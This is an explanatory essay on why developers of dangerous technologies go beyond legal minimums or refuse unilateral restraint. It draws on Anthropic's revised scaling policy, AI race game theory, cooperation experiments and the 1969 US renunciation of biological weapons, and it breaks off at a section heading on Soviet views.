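# Legal-minimum compliance and voluntary restraint among developers of dangerous technologies

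## Legal minimums, voluntary restraint and the problem of rivals

People who develop dangerous technologies, whether for a government, a company or a university, can do only what the law requires or hold back further. Some do hold back, while others say they would like to but cannot because their rivals would carry on. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, describes this difficulty in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks from its models. In it, the company sets out the safeguards that the whole industry would need as AI grows more capable, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

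Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to put safeguards in place while the rest kept training and releasing models, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The company concedes that this has not happened yet. It adopted the wording in February 2026. Until then it had promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever others did. The current version on Anthropic's policy page still had the new wording on December 2.

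A developer that declines to promise restraint may still practice it, however. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reported on November 30 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

### Where the legal minimum lies

The legal minimum is what current law requires a developer to do. Voluntary restraint is a limit on building, testing, selling or using a technology that the law does not require. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, similarly defines self-regulation as "the provision of public goods beyond that required by law". A public good is something people benefit from whether or not they helped pay for it, such as a lower risk of an epidemic. Lenox applies the term self-regulation to single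 firms as well as groups. A narrower and more useful definition covers only the rules that an industry or profession sets for its own members.

These definitions are hard to apply because the legal minimum changes, and a new technology may not have one. In September 2023 Anthropic became the first company to publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous abilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. No statute required it to. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies that have since done the same, and they describe the frameworks as a foundation for later rules in California, New York and the European Union. A company that publishes a framework today may therefore only be obeying the law.

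In much of negligence law, a minimum exists but nobody can say in advance exactly where it lies. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes with approval a passage in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he wants AI companies to stay liable for harm they cause "when they fail to exercise reasonable care". Courts decide what care was reasonable after the harm has happened, and common practice in the industry can affect their decision. Lenox points out that a firm which follows the same management practices as its peers can offer this as evidence of due diligence, even if its environmental record is below the norm. So a precaution that looks public-spirited may be meant to protect the firm against lawsuits.

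A clear rule can also go unenforced. A firm that obeys it then bears compliance costs that its law-breaking rivals avoid, which puts it in much the same commercial position as a firm that practises voluntary restraint. Its conduct is still compliance, however, and is better evidence of its respect for the law than of how it would act if there were no law.

Legislators can also lower the legal minimum. In 2025, members of the US Congress tried to block state regulation of AI without passing federal rules to replace it, which Amodei publicly opposed. If they had succeeded, a developer that kept following a cancelled state rule would have moved from compliance to voluntary restraint without changing its behavior. Such cases are informative because the law no longer explains why the developer acts as it does.

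### Acting alone, on condition or together

Unilateral restraint is restraint that one actor adopts without waiting for its rivals. Conditional restraint rests on reciprocity, with an actor promising it only if, or for as long as, rivals do the same. Collective restraint is a joint undertaking, such as a treaty, an industry code or an agreed moratorium. One plan can mix these forms. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) unilaterally committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees. He also proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments then seek terms with authoritarian ones.

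A conditional promise can start from a high or a low level of safeguards. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, as Williams and Freund read it, the company began with a high level and could lower it if competitors did not adopt similar safeguards. Now it begins lower and will adopt stronger safeguards only if others do, or if it has a clear lead. The two conditions are similar, but the starting point matters when nobody knows what rivals are doing, because a developer will then tend to stay there. This may happen often, since Anthropic warns of its own conditional promises that "in many cases, we will not have enough information" to tell whether the condition holds. Conditional restraint therefore depends heavily on verification, the means by which outsiders can tell whether an actor is keeping its promise.

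Collective restraint requires some way of dealing with cheats. A sanction is a penalty that others impose on an actor for breaking a rule or pledge, such as a fine, expulsion or loss of business. Lenox explains why modern companies find sanctions harder to arrange than some older communities did. In parts of New England, lobstermen cut the buoys off the traps of anyone who overfished. A chemical company may not destroy a competitor's property, and antitrust law forbids firms to organize a boycott. That leaves penalties that members accept voluntarily, which a firm can escape by leaving the group. AI developers face the same obstacle. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will require government support.

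Joining a voluntary programme and exercising restraint are also separate acts, so a list of signatories is a poor measure of restraint. Lenox classifies firms by both acts. "Leaders" join a programme and restrain themselves, while "loners" restrain themselves without joining. "Laggards" join for the reputation and change little. "Free riders" do neither and benefit from the restraint of others.

### Why rivals matter

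A developer that holds back bears the burden of its restraint, while everyone benefits from the smaller chance of disaster, including competitors who gave up nothing. Lenox explains that precautions raise a firm's unit costs, and that rivals with lower costs can push the market price down to the careful firm's costs. That firm then makes no profit and eventually goes out of business. Lenox allows for exceptions, since owners of a private company may accept lower returns, and the threat of regulation, boycotts or lawsuits can make precautions pay for themselves.

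With some dangerous systems, one release can be enough to cause the harm, so a laboratory that declines to build one may achieve very little if another laboratory builds it a few months later. By contrast, a factory that stops polluting a river leaves the water cleaner even if the factory upstream carries on.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. They asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing it. Leo Gao of OpenAI said more bluntly, in a comment reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

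*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes the labs' position as a classic prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing on whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both held back. Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, disagrees in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He believes that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. In a prisoner's dilemma, an offer to stop if the other side stops could succeed because both sides want that outcome, but a rival that would rather win the race than see it slow down has no reason to accept.

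Rivals sometimes copy restraint instead of exploiting it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls this a "Race to the Top" and describes how it works in recruitment. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei admits that the method works best for the leading company, but that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade, because Anthropic's example draws others into the race for more powerful AI as well as the race for better practices, and because Anthropic's own standards are, in Mowshowitz's view, far too low.

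### Two reasons for refusing

Developers who refuse to hold back alone tend to combine two claims, that restraint would ruin them and that it would not reduce the danger. Karnofsky makes both in one sentence about Anthropic's old policy. That policy set capability thresholds, which were levels of dangerous ability in a model at which the company would have to strengthen its safeguards or halt. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds "could be extremely damaging to the company", Karnofsky writes, "while having little discernible public benefit".

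The claim that restraint would ruin a developer can be tested against evidence about its revenue, its access to capital, the length of its lead and the patience of its customers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that when Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, Anthropic was winning the race, had just had two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Such a company could probably survive some delay, but that doesn't show it could survive a halt of several years, which Karnofsky feared the old thresholds might demand. Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, which, if true, shows that it could survive restraint on that scale.

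Whether a developer's restraint would be futile depends on how far behind its rivals are, whether they would use a pause to catch up, and whether they would then release something just as dangerous. The developer's own accounts do not help answer these questions. Karnofsky declines to name the companies he believes would seize the opportunity, so outsiders cannot check his claim.

How governments would react also matters, and predictions conflict. Karnofsky expects a long "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that the risk from its models is low but cannot convincingly show that it is high, and thinks a lone pause during that time would look like a false alarm. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have spurred collective action. According to a summary by Fudan University, Anthropic reported that a pause by a single laboratory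 "would accomplish much less", which is a weaker claim than that it would accomplish nothing.

The claim that restraint ruins a developer is separate from the claim that rivals make it futile. A government may lose almost nothing by giving up a weapon it hardly needs, even though its enemies keep theirs. A firm that alone knows how to make a dangerous product could remove the danger by stopping, but go bankrupt. Patient owners or a subsidy can save a developer from ruin, but only a change in its rivals' behaviour can keep its restraint from being futile. Anthropic's 2026 argument that a careful developer which falls behind leaves the world less safe depends on both claims being true. It also depends on the company's presence at the frontier doing more for safety than it does to hasten the race.

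### When restraint counts as having lasted

Promises are weak evidence because the people who make them can usually rewrite them. Conduct under pressure is a better guide than any reading of a policy's text. One critic in the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that a company that can change its commitment at any time has not committed to pausing. Karnofsky answers that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise its policy, but he accepts that the company is responsible for having given the impression of a stronger commitment.

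The test for every case is therefore whether the actor kept its restraint after it led to lost sales, a lost contract, a shorter lead or a military disadvantage, or after a rival declined to match it. Restraint that did not disadvantage the actor is weak evidence, because the actor may have had no use for what it gave up. Restraint that law soon replaced is also weak evidence, because nobody can know how long it would have lasted without the law. Applying the test means finding out what the actor gave up, how that disadvantaged it, what its rivals did and how long the restraint continued.

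Anthropic's promise to pause stood from September 2023 to February 2026, but that does not amount to persistence, because the promise was never tested. By the company's own account, it never faced the situation in which it would have had to stop while others went ahead. When it withdrew the promise, its leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years.

### Comparing states, industries and AI companies

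The same test applies to arms control, industry codes and AI pledges because in each, one party gives up an advantage, others share the added safety, and a competitor can take the advantage that was given up. The comparison is weaker on enforcement. No court can force states to disarm, but firms are subject to courts and legislatures, so a company can ask lawmakers to bind its competitors along with itself. Those courts also stop firms from punishing one another, whereas a government may respond to a rival's new weapon by building its own.

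AI developers have both domestic and foreign rivals. American companies share courts and a legislature, so one statute could bind them all, but their competitors in China operate under a different legal system. Axios reports that American laboratories and policymakers fear handing China the lead if they slow down alone. Easing that fear would require something closer to an arms agreement than to a statute.

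## What economic models and cooperation experiments predict

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show exactly when a rival's behavior gives a developer reason to abandon restraint. The table shows one developer's payoffs when two developers must each choose whether to show restraint or press on. The other developer's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

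| | Rival restrains | Rival presses on |
|---|---|---|
| Developer restrains | 3 | 0 |
| Developer presses on | 4 | 1 |

A developer that presses on gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival also presses on. Pressing on is better either way, so both developers do it and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by both holding back. Axios saw the AI labs as being in this situation, known as the prisoner's dilemma.

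A penalty for pressing on can reverse the result if it is greater than 1. With a penalty of 1.5, pressing on yields 2.5 against a restrained rival and minus 0.5 against one that presses on, so restraint is better in both cases. With a penalty of 0.5, pressing on is still better in both cases, so nobody's behavior changes. A fine that is too small may therefore be no better than none.

If there is no penalty and a developer that presses on alone gets 2 instead of 4, perhaps because customers distrust it or because an accident would hurt it too, restraint becomes the best reply to restraint, since 3 is more than 2. Pressing on is still the best reply to pressing on. With these numbers, each developer will show restraint if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. A believable promise of restraint can therefore be enough to get the other developer to show restraint too, whereas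 in the original game a rival that believed the promise would gain by pressing on.

Karnofsky fears competitors that would rather race than see everyone stop, and neither game fits them. Only a penalty or a change in what they stand to win would make them hold back.

### Repeated rivalry and hidden cheating

Rivals usually face each other more than once, and a developer that cheats today may be worse off for it later. The weight it gives to that later loss depends on its discount factor, d, the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. A patient developer has a d close to 1, while one that badly needs money or expects the contest to end soon has a lower d.

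Under the original payoffs, each developer could restrain itself until the other presses on, then press on in every later round. Lasting restraint is worth 3 + 3d + 3d² + …, or 3/(1 − d). A developer that presses on first gets 4 in that round and 1 in every later round, for a total of 4 + d/(1 − d). Restraint is worth at least as much as pressing on first when d is at least 1/3.

If the cheating stays hidden for one extra round, the cheating developer collects 4 twice before its rival retaliates. Its total payoff rises to 4 + 4d + d²/(1 − d), and restraint holds only if d² is at least 1/3, or d is at least about 0.58. With four extra rounds of concealment, d must be at least about 0.80. A developer with a d of 0.5 would therefore keep its promise if its rival could detect cheating immediately, but not if it could hide the cheating for one extra round.

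Verification here shortens the time in which a developer can gain by cheating, which matters most when developers are impatient. It doesn't guarantee restraint, since two developers who each expect the other to press on will still do so however often they meet. Repetition also stops supporting restraint if both developers know which round is the last. Neither can retaliate after that round, so both press on in it. Restraint in the round before then can't secure later cooperation, so both press on in that round too, and so on back to the first. A race for a technology that would permanently settle the contest has a last round of this kind.

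### Why firms exceed the law

Companies do sometimes go beyond the legal minimum without any promise from their rivals, often because somebody outside the industry has changed the payoffs.

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model firms that restrain themselves to keep consumers from campaigning for regulation. Suppose a strict law would be worth 10 to consumers and campaigning for it would cost them 4. If firms voluntarily provide 7 of the 10, the law would add only 3, so consumers would not campaign. The firms have then done more than the existing law requires but less than the strict law would have required. Using membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, Maxwell and colleagues found that American firms cut their releases of toxic chemicals as membership grew.

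*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which voters, activists and government officials all reacted as this model predicts. Fairly modest voluntary programs made each group less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part, so firms that join such a program have reason to recruit those that have not. But this motive lasts only as long as the threat of regulation, so firms lose it if a legislature credibly rules regulation out.

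A second motive is to protect a reputation that the whole industry shares, which the management scholars King, Lenox and Barnett call a "reputation commons". When outsiders cannot tell careful firms from careless ones, they punish all of them. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) cites a study in which one company's drug recall lowered the share prices of 50 rival drug makers by 1 percent, and General Motors lost more from a recall by Ford or Chrysler than the recalling company did. In the paper's own data, a chemical plant accident that injured an average number of workers lowered the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.15 percent, and by a further 0.83 percent if a worker died. These losses grew after the Bhopal gas leak of 1984 and shrank after the industry adopted a safety code.

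When firms share a reputation, each has a strong interest in its rivals' care but may still skimp on its own, because most of the benefit of its precautions goes to others. Lenox notes that the problem would largely disappear if outsiders had good information about each firm. They could then reward careful firms and punish careless ones, and a firm could profit from restraint without waiting for its rivals to show it too.

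Firms also need the tolerance of the people who live near them and buy from them. Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton (2002), in *Social Licence and Environmental Protection*, studied 14 pulp mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The mills released on average only 37 percent of the water pollutants that their permits allowed. One had spent $13 million on odor controls that no law required, and complaints fell from more than 300 a year to about 50. A mill on the waterfront of a fairly large city, in view of downtown offices and several environmental groups, had an exemplary record. Another mill in the same state, under the same laws, did much worse; it was the main employer in an isolated company town.

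The 37 percent figure overstates the mills' voluntary restraint. Some had installed extra treatment capacity to stay within the limit during a breakdown, which meant they did better than the law required on most days.

Customers were a less dependable source of restraint. One American mill cut its chlorine pollution far more than the others because European buyers worried about dioxin, a toxic by-product of bleaching, in the diapers it produced. A Canadian company invested early in chlorine-free bleaching, expecting buyers to pay extra. When they did not, the mill lost money, and the company replaced its managing director. Other mill managers saw this as a mistake to avoid. Gunningham and colleagues concluded that investors and lenders do not encourage very costly measures unless regulation forces competitors to spend as much.

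The neighbors' influence explains only part of the mills' improvement. In *Sources of Corporate Environmental Performance*, a companion study of the same mills, Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham attribute the large improvements of the previous 30 years to stricter regulation and growing political pressure. Concern for reputation pushed many mills past the legal minimum after the law had already become much stricter.

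### Starting and sustaining reciprocity

Governments in an arms race have no legislature above them and face little pressure from customers. If each will show restraint only when it expects the other to, someone has to create that expectation. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a method, which he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction (GRIT).

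Under Osgood's plan, a government announces a small concession as part of a series and invites its rival to respond in kind. It then makes the concession on schedule, however the rival responds, and in a way the rival can check. If the rival reciprocates, the next step can be larger. If the rival tries to exploit the concession, the government resists that particular move without abandoning the plan. Throughout, it keeps enough weapons to retaliate against an attack.

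GRIT's early steps are unilateral restraint, and its later, riskier steps are conditional. Each early step is small, so the government loses little if a rival exploits it, and there are several, so a suspicious rival has time to notice a pattern. The matched American and Soviet arms cuts of 1991 began similarly. But GRIT can only reveal whether a rival is willing to reciprocate. If the rival prefers to race, the government takes a series of small losses before learning that the rival won't reciprocate.

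The political scientist Robert Axelrod tested strategies for repeated exchanges in a computer tournament, described in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). Fourteen submitted programs and one that moved at random played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in matches of 200 rounds. The winner was "tit for tat", which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 62 entries. Tit for tat won again, even though the entrants knew it had won the first.

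Tit for tat can never score more than its opponent in a single match. It won because it did well with many opponents while limiting its losses against the rest. In the first tournament, the eight highest-scoring programs never defected first.

A small group of reciprocators can also survive among rivals that always press on. With the payoffs in the table and a d of 0.9, two developers playing tit for tat earn 30 each over time, and two that always press on earn 10 each. A developer that plays tit for tat against a constant presser earns 9, because it loses only the first round. Reciprocators therefore average more than the 10 that constant pressers earn from each other if more than one in 21 of their dealings are with other reciprocators. This gives some support for starting with a small coalition, as long as its members can direct their restraint at one another.

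Mistakes are a serious problem for strict reciprocity. If one of two tit-for-tat players wrongly believes that the other has cheated, it retaliates, the other responds in kind, and the two keep punishing each other in alternate rounds. If players instead retaliate permanently, a single false alarm ends restraint for good. Occasional forgiveness can break the cycle of retaliation, but it also lets a real cheat go unpunished in some rounds. Players therefore need verification to correct false suspicions as well as to detect cheating.

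### Groups that contain free riders

When there are more than two developers, one that retaliates against a cheater by dropping its own restraint also harms every rival that held back. Economists study this problem with public-goods experiments, in which people decide how much of their own money to put into a project that benefits the whole group.

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, placed 44 students at the University of Zurich in groups of four and gave each of them 20 tokens, worth real money, to keep or put into a shared project. Every token put into the project paid 0.4 tokens to each member, so the contributor lost 0.6 while the group as a whole gained 0.6. Each member would end with 20 tokens if nobody contributed and 32 if everyone contributed everything. If one member kept all 20 tokens while the other three contributed all of theirs,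 that member would end with 44 and the others with 24 each.

The students stated how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the other three. A die roll then selected one member of each group whose answers would count for real money, while the rest made an ordinary contribution. The students played only once and anonymously, so nobody could gain by building a reputation.

Half of the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. About 30 percent gave nothing, regardless of what the others gave. Another 14 percent roughly matched the others up to half of the endowment and then gave less as the others gave more. Most conditional cooperators favored themselves slightly. They offered more than the average they were responding to in only about 12 percent of their answers.

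Such a mixture is unstable even when conditional cooperators are perfectly fair. In a group of four, suppose three people each give exactly what the other members gave on average in the last round, and the fourth never gives. If the three start at 12 tokens each, they give 8 in the next round, then 5.3, then 3.6. Cooperation collapses even though most of the group still wants to cooperate.

This kind of decline is common in longer experiments. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) cites a survey of 12 studies in which people first contributed 40 to 60 percent of their money on average. By the last round, 73 percent of the 1,042 participants gave nothing.

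Fehr and Gächter then tested whether punishment could stop the decline. The 112 students played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it, in an order that varied by group. In the rounds with punishment, members saw one another's individual contributions and could pay to reduce one another's earnings. The first penalty point cost the punisher one token and took 10 percent of the target's earnings from that round, and further points cost more.

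In groups whose members stayed together, the average contribution in the last round was 3.2 tokens out of 20 without punishment and 18.2 with it, according to the 1999 working-paper version of the study. When the researchers reshuffled the groups every round, the figures were 1.9 and 12.3. Students gave the heaviest punishments to those who had contributed furthest below the average, although punishing brought them no material gain. Contributions jumped as soon as punishment became possible and dropped as soon as the researchers removed it, which suggests that the threat of punishment caused much of the increase. Two of the ten fixed groups still ended well short of full cooperation.

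Antitrust law limits how firms can punish each other, so their situation is closer to that of the experimental groups without punishment. The experiments therefore predict that a voluntary code without sanctions will weaken over time if some members free-ride, even if most joined in good faith.

### From students to firms and states

Laboratory experiments are good at isolating causes. Fehr and Gächter changed only whether players could punish each other, so they could attribute the difference in contributions to punishment. Fischbacher and colleagues ruled out reputation as a motive, so their results show that many people reciprocate even when it doesn't pay. A theory of restraint that assumes everyone is selfish is therefore wrong about people, at least when the stakes are small.

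The percentages do not carry over to companies or governments. The 44 students earned an average of about $21, and none had shareholders, voters or a payroll. Lenox expects owners to remove managers who give up profits for the public good. If so, a market could contain far fewer conditional cooperators than a classroom. Executives and officials also do not see an accurate list of what everyone contributed after each round.

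Other differences make restraint more likely in real industries. The students could not talk, sign contracts or ask a government to bind everyone, and they all had the same stake in the project. Real industries often include a few large firms with much more to lose than the rest. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, a ten-year study of chemical companies, found evidence that firms stayed in a voluntary program to sustain it for the industry's benefit, although outsiders benefited too. Laboratory experiments can help identify which conditions to look for in real cases, but they cannot show how often companies or governments will meet them.

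### Races to build powerful AI

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then researchers at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, modeled an AI race that only one team can win. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that gives everyone a payoff of 0. If the AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, or how much a team minds losing to a rival.

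When two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by L, the trailing team can win by setting its safety just over L below the leader's safety level, s. This gives it an expected payoff of about s − L. If it accepts defeat, it expects (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. It will therefore undercut the leader if s exceeds L/e, so L/e is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being undercut. With a lead of 0.2 and maximum enmity (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level to 0.4. If e is 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

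Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams can also raise the danger, especially when cutting safety matters more to winning than skill does. To their surprise, the danger also rises when teams know how their capabilities compare, because teams that are nearly level will cut safety to get ahead. Without that knowledge, a team may cut safety and gain nothing, so it does best to keep it if differences in capability are likely to be large.

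The two results concern different kinds of information, which resolves the apparent conflict with the case for verification. Restraint in the repeated game depends on knowing whether a rival has kept its promise, while the danger in the race model comes from knowing how close the rival is. An inspector who checks compliance with a pause may well learn both, so a verification scheme for AI would be safer if it could confirm compliance without revealing how far each developer has got.

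The model also assumes a single race with no regulator, no binding agreement and no later round in which to retaliate. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman question whether states in such a race face a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would risk war and loss of control over the technology, both of which would also harm the winner. They call this a trust dilemma, in which each state would prefer to hold back if it could be confident that the other would too. That corresponds to the game in which pressing on alone has a payoff of 2. If they are right, verification could largely replace penalties, but only between governments that judge the danger in the same way.

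## The United States gives up biological weapons, 1969

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon announced at the White House that the United States would give up all biological weapons, whether they killed people or only made them ill (*Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon, 1969). He limited future work to defense against disease and told the Defense Department to recommend how to dispose of its stocks. He did not make these decisions depend on what other countries did.

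The law required the United States to do almost none of this. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibits the first use of gas and germ weapons in war, but it does not stop a country from making or storing them, and the Senate had never approved it. Congress had only begun to intervene. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970) lists a military procurement act, approved six days before Nixon's announcement, that restricted the transport and open-air testing of these agents. The act made the program harder to run but did not require the government to end it.

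### What officials thought the weapons were worth

Nixon's defense secretary, Melvin Laird, had asked for a review in April 1969 because he expected public criticism of the chemical and biological programs to grow. The staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president on foreign and military policy, summarized the results in October. They thought the effects of germ weapons were too hard to predict or confine. Retaliation with germs would also come too late, because the United States would have to detect the attack, launch its own and then wait for people to fall ill. In an all-out war with the Soviet Union, nuclear weapons would probably make germs redundant. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, favored research for defense only.

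*NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), the minutes of a National Security Council meeting on October 30, records the disagreement. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, asked why the country would need germs if it used nuclear weapons. Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, speaking for the Joint Chiefs, said that would depend on how much destruction the country wanted. He also warned that a strict nuclear arms agreement might leave the United States facing a strong Soviet germ force with nothing to match it. He wanted to keep an agent for use in a war over an island, where it would give the defenders a high fever for a week or ten days. But he acknowledged that the country had no militarily significant quantity of lethal germ weapons.

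If the majority was right, keeping biological weapons hurt the country politically and brought no military gain, whatever the Soviet Union did, so the United States did not face a prisoner's dilemma.

The officials all thought germ weapons could do harm. Vannoy called them highly effective against civilians, and another official said American experiments had shown that they would work extremely well in any air-conditioned building. The whole group agreed that a country could acquire germ weapons before nuclear ones. According to the staff summary, virtually any industrial nation could produce the agents.

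Arms control scholar Jonathan Tucker suggests a further motive in *Biological warfare*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. He finds it plausible that American planners feared hostile poorer countries would adopt biological weapons as a "poor man's atomic bomb". The United States had a large nuclear arsenal, so it had more to lose than to gain from a cheap alternative. By renouncing the weapons, Nixon could suggest that they weren't worth the effort, a message Tucker calls misleading because secret field trials had demonstrated their killing power. On this reading, Nixon's example was aimed less at Moscow than at governments that had not yet started a program.

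Protests at home and abroad against the American use of herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam also influenced the decision. According to *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001), the administration felt an urgent need to respond. The biologist Matthew Meselson, a former Harvard colleague of Kissinger's, had given Kissinger studies of the high risks and limited usefulness of biological weapons. The day after the announcement, Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson, the previous president, could not have achieved this. Nixon did not, however, give up herbicides or tear gas.

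### Toxins, stockpiles and continuing research

The announcement did not make clear whether the renunciation covered toxins, and officials disagreed about it. Toxins are poisons that living things produce, such as the botulinum toxin that causes botulism, but unlike germs, they cannot reproduce. The American stock included 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin and a few hundred pounds of a bacterial toxin meant to incapacitate. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option of making more.

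Gerard Smith, who directed the government's arms control agency, opposed keeping toxins. In *U.S. Policy on Toxins*, a memorandum to Kissinger, he argued that the military case for them was unpersuasive and that keeping them would damage the credibility of the November announcement. He also saw some risk that American interest in toxins would encourage other countries to pursue them. Nixon renounced toxins in February 1970, whether produced by bacteria or by chemical synthesis. The administration had promised restraint in public, and protecting the reputation this gave it became a reason for further restraint.

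The military destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972, with reporters watching. An inventory from July 1970 included 220 pounds of anthrax. Giving up the weapons saved money. The Defense Department planned to halve its spending on biological research, from about $20 million a year to $10 million, and to give the federal health department the laboratories at Fort Detrick, Maryland, and the production plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas. The stocks would not have lasted anyway, because biological agents decay and the military had stopped replacing them during the review.

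Defensive research continued, and its limits were vague. Nixon's secret order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), permitted work on the offensive properties of germs where needed to decide on defenses. At the October meeting, Vannoy had said that nobody could test a defense without an offensive weapon. Vincent McRae, of the White House science office, proposed excluding engineering development, the stage that makes quick production possible. The renunciation was reversible, but officials estimated that the country would need two to three years to go from research to production if it started from scratch.

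Not every government agency obeyed the order. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had kept a small store of biological agents and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax. If a president could go five years without knowing that the CIA had ignored the ban, a foreign government had little chance of confirming that the whole country had obeyed it.

### A treaty without inspections

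In August 1969, Britain proposed a treaty banning biological weapons. When Nixon endorsed the treaty's principles in November, only Canada had supported it. Many governments objected to dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical ones. The Soviet Union opposed the plan until 1971, then negotiated the final wording with the United States. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on April 10, 1972, and took effect on March 26, 1975. It bans the development, production, stockpiling, acquisition and transfer of these weapons.

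According to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the American and Soviet negotiators removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, but the Soviet Union could veto any action there.

The October minutes help explain why American officials could accept such a treaty. Vannoy said that without on-site inspections, the United States had "zero capability" to determine whether a country could produce germ weapons. But William Cargo of the State Department said verification would matter less if the United States was going to limit itself to research anyway. His colleague Richard Pedersen agreed, adding that once the United States had limited itself unilaterally, it could support the treaty for whatever it might gain from it. A treaty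 that restrained even a few other countries would be a gain, because the United States had already given up the weapons.

The reasoning was sound on its own terms, but acting on it made cheating safer, because a cheater was unlikely to be detected and, unlike in the repeated game, faced no threat of retaliation in kind. In 2001 the George W. Bush administration rejected a proposed protocol that would have added monitoring to the convention. The administration doubted that anyone could verify compliance and feared that the protocol would put American biodefense work and companies' secrets at risk.

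### The Soviet expansion

The Soviet Union had run a biological weapons program since 1928. At the end of 1971, as the treaty neared completion, the Communist Party leadership approved a massive expansion. The new program used genetic engineering to make germs that were harder to treat or identify. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a new and nominally civilian organization.

Milton Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 Soviet facilities for research, development and production, as well as a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight production plants were kept in reserve, able to make thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. By 1990 Soviet scientists had tested 13 agents and their delivery systems. Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a 2012 history by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, puts the workforce at 65,000,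 including support staff. The delivery systems could reach no part of the United States except Alaska, so Leitenberg infers that Europe and China were the likely targets.

The Soviet program expanded largely for internal reasons. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, gives a central role to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the party leadership. Soviet genetics had fallen far behind the West, and Ovchinnikov seems to have concluded that only a military program would attract enough money for it to catch up. He reportedly said that the leadership would not pay for ten drugs but would fully support one weapon, though the quotation may be apocryphal. His ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the biological weapons program.

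Smirnov had opponents in the Defense Ministry, who thought the program ineffective and unnecessary now that Soviet nuclear forces were growing. The same argument had just prevailed in Washington, and Zilinskas thinks Nixon's example may have strengthened the opponents' case, but they lost. His account is partly inference, since documents from the time of the Soviet decision remain secret.

### What Soviet officials believed about the Americans

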